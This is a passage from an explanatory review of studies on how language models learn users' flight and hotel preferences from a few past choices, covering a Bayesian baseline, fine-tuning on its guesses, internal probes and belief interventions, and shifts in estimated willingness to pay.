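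Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that the models cannot learn the reversal. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

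After seeing eight examples with reversed labels, Llama 3.1 8B followed the reversed labels about 52% of the time on two sets of film reviews. With no examples, it labelled more than 90% of the reviews correctly. The reversed examples stopped the model from reliably using the labels' usual meanings but did not get it to adopt the reversed ones.

Eight examples may be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned to follow reversed labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. The kind of task also matters. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with little more than a billion parameters learned reversed labels when the answer depended on understanding a text in the prompt. Fine-tuning still seems to be more reliable.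 When Bornschein and colleagues reversed all the answers in a yes-or-no reasoning task, prompting alone did very badly and fine-tuning did much better.

A reversal is also easier to learn than a buyer's weights, because one rule covers every example. To predict which condo Vera would choose, a model would have to reverse its expectations about floor space and ceilings, keep its expectation about price, and work out how much each attribute matters.

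### The flight task

Qiu and colleagues gave models this kind of problem using their 624 simulated flight buyers. Each buyer has weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price, ranging from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. The model has five rounds to learn these weights. Each round presents three flights and ends with feedback. After every round, the researchers also tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, without feedback. The accuracy figures below come from those tests.

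For comparison, the researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that does the probability calculation exactly. Here is one step of such a calculation with only two possible buyers. A bargain hunter has weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration, a busy traveller has −0.5 on price and −1 on duration, and neither cares about the other two features. Both dislike high prices and long flights, so they differ only in the sizes of their weights.

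| | Duration, scaled | Price, scaled | Bargain hunter's utility | Busy traveller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.85 |
| Flight 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Flight 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Suppose buyers follow the logistic choice rule, extended to three options, with a noise setting of 0.2. The busy traveller then takes flight 2 with a probability of 0.685 and the bargain hunter with a probability of 0.222. If the two buyers were equally likely beforehand and the buyer takes flight 2,

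P(busy traveller) = (0.5 × 0.685) / (0.5 × 0.685 + 0.5 × 0.222) = 0.755

A learner who had been 90% sure that the person choosing was a bargain hunter would now see only about a 25% chance that they were a busy traveller. A second, equally informative choice would raise that to about 50%, and a third to about 75%.

The simulated buyers never make mistakes, so the Bayesian assistant uses a stricter version of the rule. It starts with all 624 buyers equally likely and eliminates every buyer who would have chosen differently. In the example, a single choice of flight 2 would eliminate the bargain hunter. To make a recommendation, the assistant averages the remaining buyers' weights and picks the flight with the highest utility under those averages.

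Five rounds are not enough to identify every buyer. Some pairs of the 624 buyers always make the same choices because one buyer's weights are exactly double the other's, which leaves 544 distinct sets of preferences. Five choices among three flights have only 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes, so even the Bayesian assistant has to guess some of the time.

### Results without training

| | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
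|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People (48 of the buyers) | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random picks would be right 33% of the time. I roughly calculate that a model using the same fixed weights for every buyer would be right about 35% of the time. Such a model always recommends a flight at one end of its own scale, and those flights are more often a buyer's favourite than flights in the middle. Gemma 2 9B therefore did hardly better than if it had ignored the buyer's choices. The best untrained model, Llama 3.3 70B, needed five choices to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian assistant had after one.

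More evidence didn't help Gemma 2 9B, which was still at 37% accuracy after 30 rounds. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help either. When the prompt included the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the buyer in words, the model no longer had to infer anything, but its accuracy only rose to 38%. So the low scores come partly from a failure to apply weights the model has been given, not only from a failure to learn them.

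Gemma's stated beliefs about the buyer's preferences were somewhat better than its recommendations. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated buyer ask Gemma questions such as how much the buyer cares about price on a scale from 1 to 5, and then had a program use the answers to choose flights. This raised accuracy from 37% to 48%, partly because the program did the arithmetic. By contrast, the early Qwen3 checkpoints in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment chose well but reported their weights badly.

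All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues also leave open how models trained to reason in words would do. The more recent *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on different tasks, in which they had to estimate hidden quantities as evidence arrived over several turns. The larger models accumulated evidence better and occasionally matched the correct Bayesian answer. Larger models also did better in the flight task, but neither test covers today's strongest systems.

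The coarse grid of weights also limits what these scores can show about the sizes of the weights. By another rough calculation, a learner who knew only whether each buyer liked, disliked or ignored each feature would pick the right flight nearly 90% of the time, more than the Bayesian assistant's 81%. A score of 60% or 75% is therefore good evidence that a model has adapted to a buyer, but not that it has worked out how strong the buyer's preferences are.

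### Ordinary and unusual buyers

If untrained models mostly fall back on common sense, they should do well for buyers with ordinary tastes and badly for others. An appendix to the study reports this pattern for Gemma 2 9B. Qiu and colleagues measured how far each buyer's weights were from the average of the model's stated expectations. The distances ranged from 0 to about 2, and the model's final accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance. Distance made very little difference to the accuracy of the Bayesian assistant, which treats all buyers as equally likely.

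The researchers also asked 500 people to rate their own flight preferences. Untrained Gemma was right about 60% of the time on the simulated buyers whose weights matched those ratings, compared with 37% across all 624. A company that tested its travel assistant only on typical customers could easily mistake good initial guesses for learning from their bookings.

Seeing more bookings could make the guesses worse. The same people then chose flights in five rounds. Only 60% of their choices matched their ratings, so the researchers also ran a test in which the right answers followed from the ratings. Untrained Gemma started with the highest accuracy of any model but became less accurate as it saw more of the person's choices.

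In a blog post about the study, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, which stated before seeing any choices that it expected users to prefer cheap, short and early flights. It fits Gemma 2 9B less well, because Gemma mostly predicted no preference, apart from a moderate one for fewer stops. Gemma's stated expectations may differ from the ones it acts on, however. The paper's own example of always picking the cheapest flight comes from the people who played the assistant.

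### Why imperfect guesses taught more

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each buyer. Unlike preference training, this aims to teach the model a procedure it can apply to whatever choices appear in the prompt, rather than to store any one buyer's weights in its parameters.

The study compared two kinds of training example. In one, the model learned to recommend the flight the buyer wanted, and in the other it learned to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, even when that was wrong.

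| Accuracy after round 5 | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |

None of the training examples involved hotels, so the models must have learned something more general than facts about flights.

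Training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training on correct answers, probably because the correct answer often depends on something the model cannot know. In the first round, the prompt contains no information about the buyer. Two conversations can begin with the same three flights, but the correct answer will be flight 1 for a bargain hunter and flight 2 for a busy traveller. Training on correct answers therefore pushes the model toward different answers to the same prompt. The Bayesian assistant would recommend the same flight to both buyers because its recommendations depend only on what is in the prompt, so a model can learn to compute them.

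With unlimited data, the two kinds of training might produce similar models. If three quarters of the buyers who fit the evidence want flight 1, a model trained on correct answers should eventually give flight 1 a probability of 75% and recommend it. Copying the assistant would then just be a faster and less noisy way to learn the same thing. But the researchers tried training on more conversations and saw no significant improvement, so a shortage of data may not be the full explanation.

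They did rule out two simpler explanations. One was that any wrong answers help, by stopping the model from fitting its training data too closely. But Gemma's final accuracy was only 45% when they trained it on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, which is roughly how often the assistant errs. The other was that Gemma benefits from the assistant's assumption that all buyers are equally likely, which happens to be true of the simulated ones. But Gemma still reached 71% when the assistant started from Gemma's own expectations, and 66% when it started from the opposite expectations.

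When simulated buyers chose the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma trained on the assistant's guesses was more accurate than the assistant. One inconsistent choice can make the assistant permanently rule out the buyer's true preferences, and the trained model seems not to have learned this flaw.

### Are the beliefs in the network, and does the model use them?

In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internal workings of these same models to find out whether a model that recommends flights as the Bayesian assistant does also represents what the buyer is probably like, and whether its recommendations depend on that representation.

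The researchers first trained probes on the internal activity of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. For each of the four features, a probe was trained to predict the probabilities that the Bayesian assistant would give to the five possible weights. The researchers measured the error as a divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A probe that always gave the five weights equal probability would have an error of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. In the model trained on the assistant's guesses, the error fell to about 0.25 in the middle layers (roughly 15 to 25). In the model trained on correct answers, it fell to about 0.40, and in the untrained model it stayed near that of the equal-probability probe.

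Both trained models therefore encode estimates of the buyer's weights. To test whether the models use these estimates, the researchers replaced them. They averaged the model's internal activity over the 500 conversations that most strongly suggested, for example, a buyer who likes long flights. They then mixed this average in equal parts with the model's activity in another conversation, at eight neighbouring layers and 33 consecutive tokens.

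A model that uses its beliefs should now act as if the buyer likes long flights. This should change its recommendation in some cases, but not where another feature still decides the choice. The researchers identified the cases that should change by making the same change to the Bayesian assistant's beliefs. They measured the model's accuracy separately on cases where it should switch to a particular flight and cases where it should keep its recommendation, then averaged the two to get a balanced accuracy. A model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.50.

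| Gemma 2 9B | Trained on the assistant's guesses | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement when a program chooses from the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy after changing the beliefs | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The model trained on the assistant's guesses mostly redirected its recommendations as it should. (Adding random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.) The model trained on correct answers barely responded, even though the probes could read much about the buyer from its activity. The second row of the table is further evidence that a network can encode a weight without fully using it. When the researchers fed the second model's decoded beliefs into the assistant's formula, the result agreed with the assistant 9 percentage points more often than the model's own recommendations did.

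This contrast may be a little overstated. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens for the intervention by experimenting on the model trained on the assistant's guesses, and the other model might use its beliefs at different layers or tokens. A breakdown by feature in their appendix also gives the other model an average of 0.54 instead of 0.52. When other model families received the same kind of training as the better model, changing the beliefs had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B.

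Using the beliefs of the model trained on the assistant's guesses, the model trained on correct answers rose from 0.52 to 0.61. In the reverse swap, the model trained on the assistant's guesses fell from 0.77 to 0.61. So performance depends on both the quality of the beliefs and how each model uses them.

The layers where a probe can decode a belief are again a poor guide to where the belief affects the model's output. In the better model, the probes could still decode the beliefs in the upper layers, but changing the beliefs there had no effect. Changes to a single layer and token also had no effect, which suggests that the model spreads the information over much of the conversation.

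The model seems to draw on all the past choices at once rather than update an estimate of the buyer after each round, though neither method describes it fully. The researchers tested this by blocking parts of the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Agreement with the assistant dropped from 0.84 to 0.68 when they left only the connections needed to collect all the past choices at once, and to 0.56 when they left only those needed to pass an estimate from round to round.

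These interventions set a buyer's preference to one extreme or the other, so they mainly test whether the model tracks the preference's direction. A finer test would change a belief about the price weight from −1 to −0.5 and check whether the model starts to accept slightly more expensive flights.

### How past choices change willingness to pay

Trade-offs in money show the sizes of weights more directly. In their February 2026 hotel study, Reusens and colleagues also added a user's past choices to the prompt and re-estimated the models' willingness to pay (the ratio of an attribute's weight to the price weight). One version of the prompt contained three past choices in which the user had always taken the more expensive room.

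| Value of hotel club access | No past choices | Three expensive past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$1,874 | about HK$12,000 |
| GPT-4o | HK$1,349 | about HK$11,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$849 | about HK$8,500 |

The prices of two rooms never differed by more than HK$1,600. Any value above that means the model would choose the room with club access whatever the prices, if the rooms were otherwise the same. The large numbers in the last column are therefore best read as a sign that the price weight has fallen almost to zero.

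If only the price weight had shrunk, the values of all the other attributes would have risen by the same factor. Llama's rose by factors ranging from 2.5 for a guest smartphone to 25.7 for the view. The past choices may have changed the other weights too, but much of this spread is probably noise. Swapping the order of the rooms had by itself changed Llama's value for the view from HK$511 to HK$193.

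Cheap past choices had a less consistent effect. Showing three cheap choices lowered the value of club access in all three models, as one would expect, but raised the value of the view. Showing a single cheap choice, which the researchers designed to be as clear as possible, lowered every value for Llama and Gemini but raised every value except the minibar's for GPT-4o.

Past choices can also mislead a model when combined with other information about the user. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company pays for everything and included the three expensive choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro began to choose as though a higher price were an advantage in itself. Reusens and colleagues suggest that it was equating price with comfort. The user might like paying more, but it is much more plausible that they chose the more expensive rooms because their company was paying.

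A few choices in a prompt can greatly change a model's preference weights, including those of a strong 2026 model. It is unclear whether the weights change by the right amount, because the researchers picked the past choices by price alone rather than with a set of hidden weights, so there are no target weights to compare with the results.

An experiment with Plunkett and colleagues' characters could fill this gap. Researchers would put Jason Bourne's 50 training choices into a prompt, have a model that hasn't been fine-tuned choose between new vacuums, and estimate its weights in the usual way. They could compare its choice fit with GPT-4o's 0.84 after fine-tuning on the same number of choices per character. They could also shorten the list to see how quickly the fit declines. The simple averaging method from the section on estimating weights would produce weights that correlate with the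 target weights at about 0.94 from 50 choices and about 0.66 from five. A model that did much worse would not be using all the information in the prompt.
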